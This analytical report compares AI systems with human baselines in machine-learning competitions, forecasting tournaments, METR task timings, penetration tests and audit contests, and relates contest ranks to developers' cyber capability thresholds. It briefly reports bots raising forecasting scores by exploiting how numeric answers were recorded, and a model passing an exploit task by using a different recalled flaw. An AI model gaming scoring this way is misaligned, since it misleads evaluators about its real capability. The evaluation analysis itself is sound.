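The best agent in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, software that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions and beat the median human entrant in 29.4%. When it had eight attempts at each competition and only the best counted, it won medals in 34.1%. The supporting software mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two less specialized tools.

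The agent won gold in 9.4% of competitions, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, although far more places on a leaderboard earn bronze than gold. A fairly strong entrant should win bronze more often than gold. A few of the competitions had probably become easy with newer tools, so that the agent either beat nearly the whole field or fell well short. Some of the substituted test sets may also have been easier than the originals. Chan and colleagues point out that o1-preview averaged seven golds, when a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, but they caution that the conditions differed.

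The researchers checked for training-data contamination and found no clear effect on GPT-4o. It won medals at a rate of 8.5% with the original task descriptions and 8.4% with versions rewritten to hide which competitions they came from.

Agents have improved a lot since then. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of the 75 competitions and gold in 22.67%, so more than half of its medals were again gold. The paper suggests that the agent can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on some tasks. The medals are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the human competitors had older tools and many may not have been researchers.

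*EurekAgent* (2026) reports a much higher medal rate, 85.71%, but on only seven competitions, drawn from the benchmark's 22 easiest. The researchers ran the agent once on each, so it won medals in six of the seven, which gives a Wilson interval of 49% to 97%. The comparison with other agents is somewhat conservative because the researchers used the top of each rival's reported score range. The 85.71% rate is still not comparable with a score on all 75 competitions, and the medal rate on the full set in late 2026 could be much higher than 43.56%.

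### The open Metaculus Cup

In forecasting contests, entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so neither people nor models can have seen the answers. Metaculus holds an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, several times a year. The autumn edition is open to both new and experienced forecasters and offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports about fifty questions per season.

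AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, names the winner as Mantic, a London start-up, in a field of 676. Its headline describes all 676 as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Cup is open to anyone and draws a mixed crowd, so the headline overstates the strength of the field.

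The order at the top was also unstable. In the standings on 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people came next, and Mantic's bot was fifth with 533 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems held five of the top ten places. If those ten entrants had been equally good and chance had decided their final order, AI systems would have taken the top two places 22% of the time. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places, and an AI from the start-up Preseen, with which de Neufville works, had come third. Together, the two results suggest that the best AI systems are competitive with the best people who enter, but not that they are clearly ahead.

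As in security contests, a percentile in the Cup depends on which entrants the evaluator counts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the ranks of simple bots that Metaculus ran, first among everyone and then among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

| Cup | Bot's rank | All human entrants | Position | Frequent forecasters | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37 | 551 | top 6.7% | 51 | top 72.5% |
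| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 539 | top 4.3% | 42 | top 54.8% |
| Spring 2026 | 33 | 1,130 | top 2.9% | 54 | top 61.1% |

In spring 2026, the same bot ranked 33rd both among all entrants, which put it in the top 3%, and among those who took part regularly, which put it in the bottom half. Apparently, everyone who beat it took part regularly. Most of the other entrants had answered too few questions to compete for a high place, so beating them is little evidence of how well the bot forecasts.

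### Ten selected professionals

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots. The human baseline is a group of "Pro Forecasters" who answer some of the same questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Metaculus chooses them for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days per question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period, so neither side had much more recent news than the other. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's individual score reflects some help from the others.

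Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, so no bot could earn its place through luck on the shared questions. The analysts then combined each side's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams. On a question that resolves yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots gave an event a 60% probability, the Pros gave it 70%, and it happens, the bots score −15.4. If it does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to "no".

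Over six tournaments, the bot team averaged:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the last of these, with a p-value of 0.935. The bots would score −0.26 if they gave 69.8% to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%, and −20 if they gave it about 57%. The bots have closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year.

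Despite the statistical tie, either team could be modestly better than the other, because there were too few questions to detect a small difference. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6.5 to 6.

### The same bots against different people

AI systems beat every human entrant in the summer Cup, but in the summer FutureEval tournament ten professionals finished level with the ten best bots. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The results might differ because the professionals had been selected for skill and the Cup's entrants had not.

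That is probably part of the reason, but the contests also differed in other ways. The Cup had different questions and fewer of them. It ranks individuals, while the main FutureEval comparison is between teams, whose members' errors partly cancel out. Bots in FutureEval forecast once, in a short window. Any of these differences could change who finishes first, so the effect of the comparison group can't be isolated from the two summer results.

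Comparisons within one tournament are cleaner, but the result still depends on which humans and which bots are compared. On the summer FutureEval questions, the best bot lost to four Pros and beat the other six, so an evaluator who recruited only those six would have concluded that AI was ahead. On the same questions, the ten best bots were nearly level with the Pros, trailing by 0.26 points, but all 274 bots combined trailed by 12.08.

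ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, shows what happens when the human baseline is not refreshed. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. *The Copier Line* points out that the superforecasters' adjusted score has stayed the same since July 2024, while their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the institute's reference point for the scale moved. Someone who read only the index might think the superforecasters had got worse.

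Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and acknowledges that its own comparisons with AI use a small sample. It also says Metaculus's Pros led "by a large margin", which matches the 2025 results but not the 2026 results. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters, which should be more informative than further argument about the old scores.

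### What could transfer to security contests

Recruiting a selected group alongside the open crowd does not require automatic scoring. For example, ten auditors with known track records could review the same code as everyone else, with their findings hidden from the AI systems. Researchers could just as easily adopt the practice of choosing the AI entrant on separate tasks. In the university hacking contest where the best of 12 agent combinations tied for second, the researchers could have used other puzzles to pick one combination and reported only its result.

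Ratings could transfer too, because Elo needs only the order in which people finished, which a human judge's decisions can supply. Capture-the-flag contests could adopt ratings easily. Audit contests would first have to record everyone who made a serious attempt, including those who found nothing, and rank people by something other than prize money. They have no ready equivalent of Metaculus's count of frequent forecasters, because an audit platform has no record of which files an entrant read.

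Other advantages do depend on automatic scoring. Kaggle's measures can score any set of predictions, including one that no entrant thought of, so an evaluator can test a new agent on an old competition without a judge. Automatic scoring also lets evaluators repeat a test more times than the judges of an audit contest could review. Chan and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4o with AIDE 36 times on each of 75 competitions, for a total of 2,700 runs.

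Easy scoring matters most when the two sides are close. In spring 2026, the bots trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the average and the spread stayed the same, Metaculus would need about 800 questions before the interval excluded zero. A forecasting platform could ask that many in a few years. By comparison, the large audit contest that LucidScan entered had 72 serious flaws to find.

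Even forecasting contests need some human judgment. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament, and it changed the format of others after some bots raised their scores by exploiting how the site recorded numeric answers. But these decisions concern the wording and scoring of questions whose outcomes anyone can look up. In an audit contest, a machine can often check a working demonstration of a reported flaw, which would make precision easier to measure. Automated judging would not solve the problem with recall, because a machine can't count the flaws that nobody reported.

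## How to run a contest that yields a usable baseline

An organiser who wants an audit contest to measure human performance can start from the general recommendations of Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025). In *Position*, they drew on earlier work in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They then reviewed 115 existing baselines using a checklist based on these recommendations. They conclude that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the difference between people and AI reliably, although developers often claim "superhuman" performance.

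*HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks that ask models questions about images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and 47 gave a human score, but only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. Readers of the other 48 cannot tell whether people had ten seconds per question or ten minutes. Audit contests do slightly better because they at least publish a closing date.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Evaluators should also justify their summary figure for human performance if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. For example, they would have to explain why they compared an AI's average score with a contest winner's score.

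### How an ordinary audit contest measures up

The table shows how well an ordinary Code4rena contest meets the requirements at each stage. The reporting requirements are based on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and the rest follow from the five conditions for a credible baseline.

| Stage | Requirement | Ordinary audit contest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Realistic task | Real code from a paying sponsor | Met |
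| Design | Defined reference population | Anyone may enter | Unmet |
| Design | Several independent tasks | One codebase | Unmet |
| Recruitment | Number of people who tried | Registrations and valid findings only | Partly met |
| Recruitment | Qualifications | Platform record, little on other experience | Partly met |
| Execution | Time spent | Closing date but no hours | Partly met |
| Execution | Tools used | Published rules but no record of AI use | Partly met |
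| Execution | Reason to report every flaw | Prize shrinks with each duplicate | Unmet |
| Scoring | Independent judge and written rules | Outside judge, usually with an appeal | Met |
| Scoring | Same scoring for people and AI | AI usually scored later on a fixed answer key | Unmet |
| Reporting | Results of everyone who tried | No record of people who filed nothing | Unmet |
| Reporting | Same measure for people and AI | Recall calculable, payouts not comparable | Partly met |

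A short questionnaire could narrow some of these gaps by asking every registered entrant how many hours they worked and which AI tools they used, although some people would not answer honestly. The organiser has to choose the population, the number of codebases and the prize rule before the contest starts, and later analysis cannot fully make up for a bad choice.

### Paying experts instead

The main alternative to a contest is to recruit experts and pay them to attempt the tasks. METR's time-horizon estimates depend on this method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding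 and for finishing faster than others. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

The pay scheme unintentionally encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up on hard tasks, because they could expect to earn more by moving on to another task. Of about 460 attempts at tasks in one large set, 286 were successful and usable. METR estimated a task's length from the successful attempts alone, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues scored the contractors as if they were AI models and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the incentives.

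How an analyst treats failed attempts can change the results considerably. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for them raises AI time horizons by 28–47%, which would turn ten hours into roughly 13 to 15. But METR (March 2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. That would turn ten hours into about seven, with a range of four to ten. The two corrections address different errors and may partly cancel out.

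ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human data are therefore more reliable for tracking progress than for deciding whether a system matches a professional today.

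Part of that spread comes from familiarity with the code. On real problems in one of METR's software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to treat its human times as those of a new hire or freelancer. Contest entrants are usually new to the code too, so neither contests nor contractor timings measure what a project's own developers could find.

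Long tasks are the hardest to cover with paid experts. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks had no human baseline, so researchers estimated how long those tasks would take. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning on its methods page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest account, covers difficulty estimation and human baselines together in an appendix. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Audit contests have an advantage here because some auditors already spend weeks on one codebase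 with no guarantee of pay.

### Recruited professionals in a security test

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten security professionals through referrals and appeals to professional groups. They paid each a flat $2,000 to look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, asked for at least ten hours of work, and recorded participants' screens. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten.

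The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, while the other beat only half of them. The person who came first had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the machine that recorded the work, so the time comparison was imperfect even in a closely supervised study. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten participants were too few for meaningful statistical tests.

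The ten fees came to $20,000 in total, and each works out to $200 an hour for someone who worked exactly ten hours. The prize pool in LucidScan's contest came to $56 per submitting researcher. The more expensive hours may be the better purchase for a baseline, because the people running the study know who worked them. At $200 an hour, METR's 2,529 hours would have cost about half a million dollars, though METR may have paid different rates.

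A flat fee gives people a reason to start but little reason to keep trying when they get stuck. Contest prizes motivate people who expect to win but may do little to motivate everyone else. A recruiter can check expertise in advance, but a contest can attract skilled people a recruiter would miss, such as the winner of the zkSync contest.

Contests are more realistic in some ways, since they usually give people one to three weeks with code that a sponsor cares about. Lin and colleagues' participants had four days of access, while most professional tests of this kind last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Overall, paid experts are better for estimating how a defined group performs, while an open contest better shows how well unusually able people can do.

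### Choosing the code and the entrants

In a contest built for measurement, the organiser would recruit auditors, give them a fixed number of hours to audit unpublished code, and run the AI systems on the same code. Judges would then assess the human and AI reports together.

Unpublished code keeps the answers out of training data, but it is hard to get, because a company has to agree to show it to dozens of people and may want to delay its launch until they finish. Confidentiality agreements help, but someone can still paste the code into a commercial chatbot. The organiser should also search the code for sections copied from public projects and report results with and without them.

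Verifying entrants defines the reference population and makes it harder to enter with duplicate accounts. Identity checks alone do not establish expertise, and strictly requiring credentials could exclude people like the zkSync winner. A paid qualifying task on separate code, with the pass mark set in advance, would be fairer. It would cost perhaps a day's pay per candidate, including those who fail. Verification is weaker in a remote contest because a verified entrant can get help from a friend.

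### Three tracks

The organiser would run separate tracks for people working without AI, people working with AI, and autonomous agents. The unaided track provides the human baseline, and the assisted track shows what auditors can do with current tools. In the autonomous track, people may set up the agent but not guide it once it has started. The organiser should log every restart and every message from an operator.

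The organiser should assign auditors to the two human tracks at random. If auditors chose their own track, as teams did in NeuroGrid, those who are good with AI might prefer the assisted one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active work to speed up the same program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

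The pilot had no unaided group, and assigning people to one would be harder. Auditors who use AI every day may refuse to work without it or drop out halfway, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. The organiser can offer the unaided group a higher fee and report how many people dropped out of each track. A second human track of the same size also roughly doubles the cost of the auditors.

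### Enforcing a ban on AI

The ban on AI is the weakest part of this design if people work remotely. METR used recordings to exclude attempts that used disallowed AI tools, but a screen recording cannot capture a phone beside the keyboard. The organiser could also require a camera and a virtual machine that blocks AI services, but a determined cheat could still use another device, and auditors might object to a camera running in their homes for a week.

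Even a small amount of cheating can distort the baseline. Suppose unaided auditors find 30% of the flaws, auditors with AI find 50%, and one in five people in the unaided track secretly uses AI. The track's average rises to 34%. An agent that finds 32% would then seem slightly worse than the average unaided auditor, when it is actually slightly better.

Supervising entrants in person is a more reliable way to prevent hidden AI use. Epoch AI held its mathematics contest on site, but its entrants needed only one afternoon. Forty hours of auditing would take a working week and require travel, accommodation and supervisors, and some of the best auditors would decline. A compromise is to randomly assign a third of the unaided group to work on site. If the remote entrants do much better, hidden AI use is one explanation, though people may also work better at home.

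The organiser can also reduce the incentive to cheat. A large first prize in the unaided track would reward anyone who used AI without getting caught. Honest auditors lose less by following the rule if bonuses are smaller and if people who want to show what they can do with AI can enter the assisted track on a later codebase.

### Hours and pay

Logging hours lets organizers distinguish serious attempts from casual browsing. Lin and colleagues counted time as active if a participant had typed within a three-minute window, and found no relationship between active time and success. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results. Typing would be an even worse measure for auditors, who may read code for an hour without typing anything.

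A better log would also record which files each auditor opened and for how long. This would help distinguish flaws the auditor overlooked from flaws in code they didn't read, although opening a file is weak evidence of reading it. But auditors would have to work on the organiser's machine without some of their usual tools, and might do worse.

The organiser should pay the fee for hours completed, whether or not the auditor finds anything, so that nobody earns more by giving up early. A fixed bonus for each valid flaw would reward effort and, unlike a shared pool, wouldn't encourage auditors to skip common flaws. But the organiser would pay for duplicates, so at $200 a flaw, 40 auditors who each found the same five would receive $40,000 in bonuses. Auditors could still do very little during the required hours, so the organiser should ask each of them for brief notes on what they checked.

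### Judging people and AI together

Blind judging means the judge does not know whether a report came from a person or an agent. The organiser would remove names, put every report into the same template and mix the human and AI reports before judging. Accepted findings from both sides would go into one answer key, so an agent would get credit for flaws that people had missed. The judge may still recognise an AI's writing style. Rewriting all the reports would hide that style but could introduce technical errors.

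The cost depends largely on how many reports the judge has to read. Setting the same limit on reports for each person and each agent run would keep that number manageable, but the limit should be high enough that strong entrants rarely reach it. A second judge should assess a random sample without seeing the first judge's decisions. If the two judges disagree on one report in ten, a difference of a few points between people and AI could easily result from the judging.

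The organiser should keep all submissions, including rejected reports, along with unfiled drafts and the logs of entrants who found nothing, so that analysts could later correct judging mistakes or calculate recall under a different severity rule. The archive would contain details of unrepaired flaws, so it needs secure storage and restricted access until the sponsor has fixed them. After that, the organiser could still keep the archive out of future training data by limiting access to a few independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

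### Counting runs, time and money

Agents and people should also have comparable chances. In an evaluation from the time of OpenAI's o1-preview, METR found that agents beat experts when both had two hours, but experts did better when both had eight. A contest with a single time limit would have shown only one of these results. If the organiser records when each finding arrives, evaluators can compare people and agents after two, ten and forty hours.

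The number of runs matters as much as their length. An agent that has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in one run has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in six independent runs. The evaluator should therefore compare the combined findings of six runs with the combined findings of six auditors. To compare the agent with one auditor, the evaluator can average the results of the six runs or decide beforehand which run will count.

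Lin and colleagues recorded model costs of $291 and $944 for the two 16-hour ARTEMIS runs, compared with $2,000 for each professional. The model costs exclude the cost of building the agent and of the researcher who watched it at all times. A full account would list model costs, supervision and development separately, because development is a one-off expense and the other two recur with every run. It should also list the cost of recruiting human participants separately from their fees, which don't include it. Developers may understate their preparation time, and the organiser has no good way to check.

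### More codebases or more entrants

How many people the organiser needs depends on how many codebases they work on. Consider an invented example in which the organiser wants to estimate the gap in recall between an agent and the average auditor. The following numbers are all made up:

- The true gap varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, since the agent is better suited to some kinds of code.
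- Auditors on the same codebase differ from one another with a standard deviation of 20 points.
- Each attempt costs $5,000, made up of a $4,000 fee for 40 hours and $1,000 in bonuses.
- Each codebase costs a further $20,000 for access, preparation and judging.

If k is the number of codebases and n the number of auditors on each, with different auditors every time, the standard error of the average gap is

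√(15²/k + 20²/(k × n)).

Adding auditors to a codebase reduces only the second term, while adding codebases reduces both. The formula assumes enough agent runs that the variation between them is negligible.

| Codebases | Auditors on each | Total attempts | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | ±30 points | $220,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | ±29 points | $2,020,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | ±16 points | $280,000 |
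| 8 | 5 | 40 | ±12 points | $360,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | ±12 points | $350,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | ±9 points | $600,000 |

Increasing the number of auditors on one codebase from 40 to 400 costs an extra $1.8 million and barely narrows the interval. Spreading the original 40 attempts over eight codebases costs an extra $140,000 and more than halves the interval's width. If the agent led by 20 points, only the eight-codebase contest would provide enough evidence to rule out that auditors are better on average across codebases.

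An organiser with one codebase could easily miss this problem. An interval based only on the differences between the 40 auditors would be about ±6 points, which is correct for that codebase but far too narrow for auditing in general. The organiser also could not calculate the ±30 without data from elsewhere, because measuring how much the gap varies between codebases takes more than one. With eight codebases, the organiser can estimate that variation from the results, although allowing for uncertainty in the estimate widens the interval from ±12 to about ±15.

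The advantage depends on the invented standard deviation of 15 points. If the gap varied by only two points between codebases, the organiser would get slightly better results by spending the $360,000 on 68 auditors for a single codebase. The real variation is probably much larger than that. LucidScan's recall ranged from 49% to 86% on the four validation projects with more than ten serious flaws. Human recall might rise and fall on the same projects, though, which would keep the gap steadier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests, advises that more test items increase statistical power and that more varied items support broader conclusions.

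Using the same five auditors on all eight codebases would be easier to organise but less precise. Suppose the 20-point spread between auditors combines lasting differences in skill, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and one-off variation, with a standard deviation of 16. The interval would then be about ±16 points instead of ±12, because an unusually strong or weak group would affect every result. If 20 auditors each did two codebases, the interval would be about ±13. That small loss of precision is probably worth accepting, because repeat attempts show how consistent each auditor is and help put the codebases on a common scale.

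These calculations apply to the average auditor. To test whether an agent beats 90% of auditors, the organiser would need more people as well as more codebases, since the top tenth of a group of 20 is only two people.

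## What a contest placement can contribute to a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards apply. For cybersecurity, developers have tended to define that level by what a model could do to real computer systems, not by how many people it can beat. An AI agent could therefore beat 90% of auditors in a well-run contest without reaching any threshold in a developer's safety policy. Anyone who uses a placement as evidence has to explain what skill the rank reflects and what harm that skill could cause.

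### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

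A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Neither definition includes a contest, a ranking or a percentage of human experts. Elsewhere, though, the framework does compare models with people. For example, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if having it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

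The cyber definitions leave a lot to judgment, since they do not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a hardened target must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the cyber one. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but it still applied the 2025 definition of Critical in September.

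Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to human experts more directly, though not for hacking. One threshold covers models that would let a team develop new chemical or biological weapons without the help it would otherwise need from one of the few hundred leading specialists. Another covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company writes that it cannot yet say in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so a preset contest rank would not fit the current policy.

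Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the security researchers in its bug bounties combined. This human baseline is demanding because it pools everyone's findings, but it measures how well the company tests its safeguards, not how dangerous the model is.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Like OpenAI's, this threshold depends on consequences, so a model's rank among human hackers could only be indirect evidence that the model has reached it.

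Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. A false alarm could therefore stop development at one company and lead to extra analysis at another.

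### Hacking puzzles in OpenAI's assessments

OpenAI has used capture-the-flag puzzles as an early warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such a test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. The scores helped the company prepare, but they did not by themselves show that any model had crossed the threshold.

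By September 2026, recent models scored too close to the maximum on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag suite for the scores to distinguish between them. OpenAI retired the suite for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and replaced it mainly with tests in which models exploit flaws in real software or reverse-engineer programs without seeing the source code.

Old flaws caused problems for these tests too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects that exposure to past vulnerabilities inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. In response, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*,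 2026).

One of the new tests, Sandbox Bench, still uses the capture-the-flag format. Its 22 challenges involve flaws in real software, all but one of them previously unknown. Astra solved ten, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. Evidently the saturated suite no longer had any difficult puzzles, but the scoring method still worked.

None of these cyber tests ranks Astra against human hackers, but the same system card uses a human percentile in biology. Twelve independent experts with doctorates answered questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", its term for a preset result that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. Astra scored 48.4%.

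The 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores is an imprecise threshold because it depends mostly on the third-best expert. If the 12 were drawn at random from their profession, the third-best could be anywhere from about the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the profession, with 95% confidence. A contest could supply a similar threshold for cyber capabilities, and one with hundreds of serious entrants would give a much tighter estimate, although only for the kind of people who enter contests.

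In July, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below Critical because the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on its own, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. After further tests, including attempts on a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra met the threshold.

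### From a rank to added risk

A rank supports a claim about skill only if the evaluator knows how strong the serious entrants were, how much people helped the agent, how the developer's other entries did, and how much the rank would change in a rerun. An organiser who plans the contest as a measurement can collect most of this information.

Even well-established skill at contest tasks may not carry over to real targets. A typical hacking puzzle has no defenders who might notice an attack. Audit contests use real code, but they award prizes for finding flaws, while an attacker would also have to exploit them in a live system.

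Astra's results with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, show how large the difference can be. The model solved 20 of 22 prepared challenges at least once. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, it solved 86 of 226 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Neither model solved any of the seven in the most difficult category.

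To close this gap, an evaluator needs to test the AI on well-defended systems that nobody prepared for the test, with enough time for a long attack. Evasion deserves separate testing because contests rarely reward it. On Irregular's prepared challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws but 52% in evasion.

Even skill against real targets does not determine how much risk a model adds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or increasing the impact they could achieve. To assess either, an evaluator must know who could use the model, what they could do without it, how much each success would cost, and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm that was impossible with the tools of around 2021. It defines severe harm as thousands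 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Because cost matters so much, an agent with an unimpressive rank can add more risk than one near the top. Suppose a skilled team attacks ten targets a month and breaks into two. An agent succeeds against only 5% of targets but can attack 1,000 for the same money, so it breaks into 50. The team would probably finish ahead in a contest on a single codebase, yet the agent comes closer to OpenAI's High level, which describes removing a bottleneck to large-scale attacks.

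A first-place agent might also add little risk if only trusted defenders can use it. Contest organisers see the configuration the developer chose to enter, which may have weaker or stronger safeguards than the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals make the public product less dangerous without reducing the underlying model's capabilities.

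An argument from a contest rank to severe risk is less certain than any of its steps. If an evaluator is 90% sure that a rank reflects skill, 60% sure that such skill would carry over to defended systems, and 50% sure that skill at that level would add severe risk, the whole argument has only a 27% chance of holding. The probability that the model is dangerous could be higher, because it could be dangerous for reasons the contest did not test.

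### Arguments for and against using placements

The best reason to use a live contest is that somebody else writes new tasks and keeps the answers secret until the contest ends. OpenAI had to build its own replacement for ExploitBench when it suspected contamination. A contest would have supplied new problems that the developer hadn't chosen, and an outside organiser would have scored the answers. Developers sometimes have to change how their tests are scored, as OpenAI did when it replaced one benchmark's public grader because the grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used. The change may well have been an improvement, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of it.

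Prize money also gives strong competitors a reason to keep working on difficult problems, which METR's paid contractors sometimes lacked. A placement is much easier for outsiders to understand than an average of partial credits on exploits. A legislator may not know what ExploitBench measures but can understand that an agent came 18th in the final of an international hacking contest, and can ask how many finalists there were.

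An agent that doesn't change falls in a contest's ranking as human entrants adopt better AI tools, even though it is no less dangerous. A rule such as "apply stronger safeguards to any agent in the top 5%" would therefore become more permissive as the tools improved. An organiser could correct for this by giving the same tasks to a fixed group of people without AI tools, but that would lose much of the convenience of using an existing contest.

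Contest tasks are narrow. An agent that excels at auditing smart contracts may be only average at attacking a phone or an industrial network. The scenarios that most worry OpenAI include self-spreading attacks on widely deployed systems and major intrusions into financial networks. A single placement is also too noisy to establish a percentile precisely.

Once a placement has consequences, developers have reasons to influence it, and they can do so without lying. A start-up that sells a hacking agent will want to enter many contests and announce the best result. A large developer about to release a model may prefer to stay out, enter a weaker version or spend little on tooling, because a high rank could delay the release. An organiser can require entrants to register in advance and agree to have their results published, but cannot make a developer enter.

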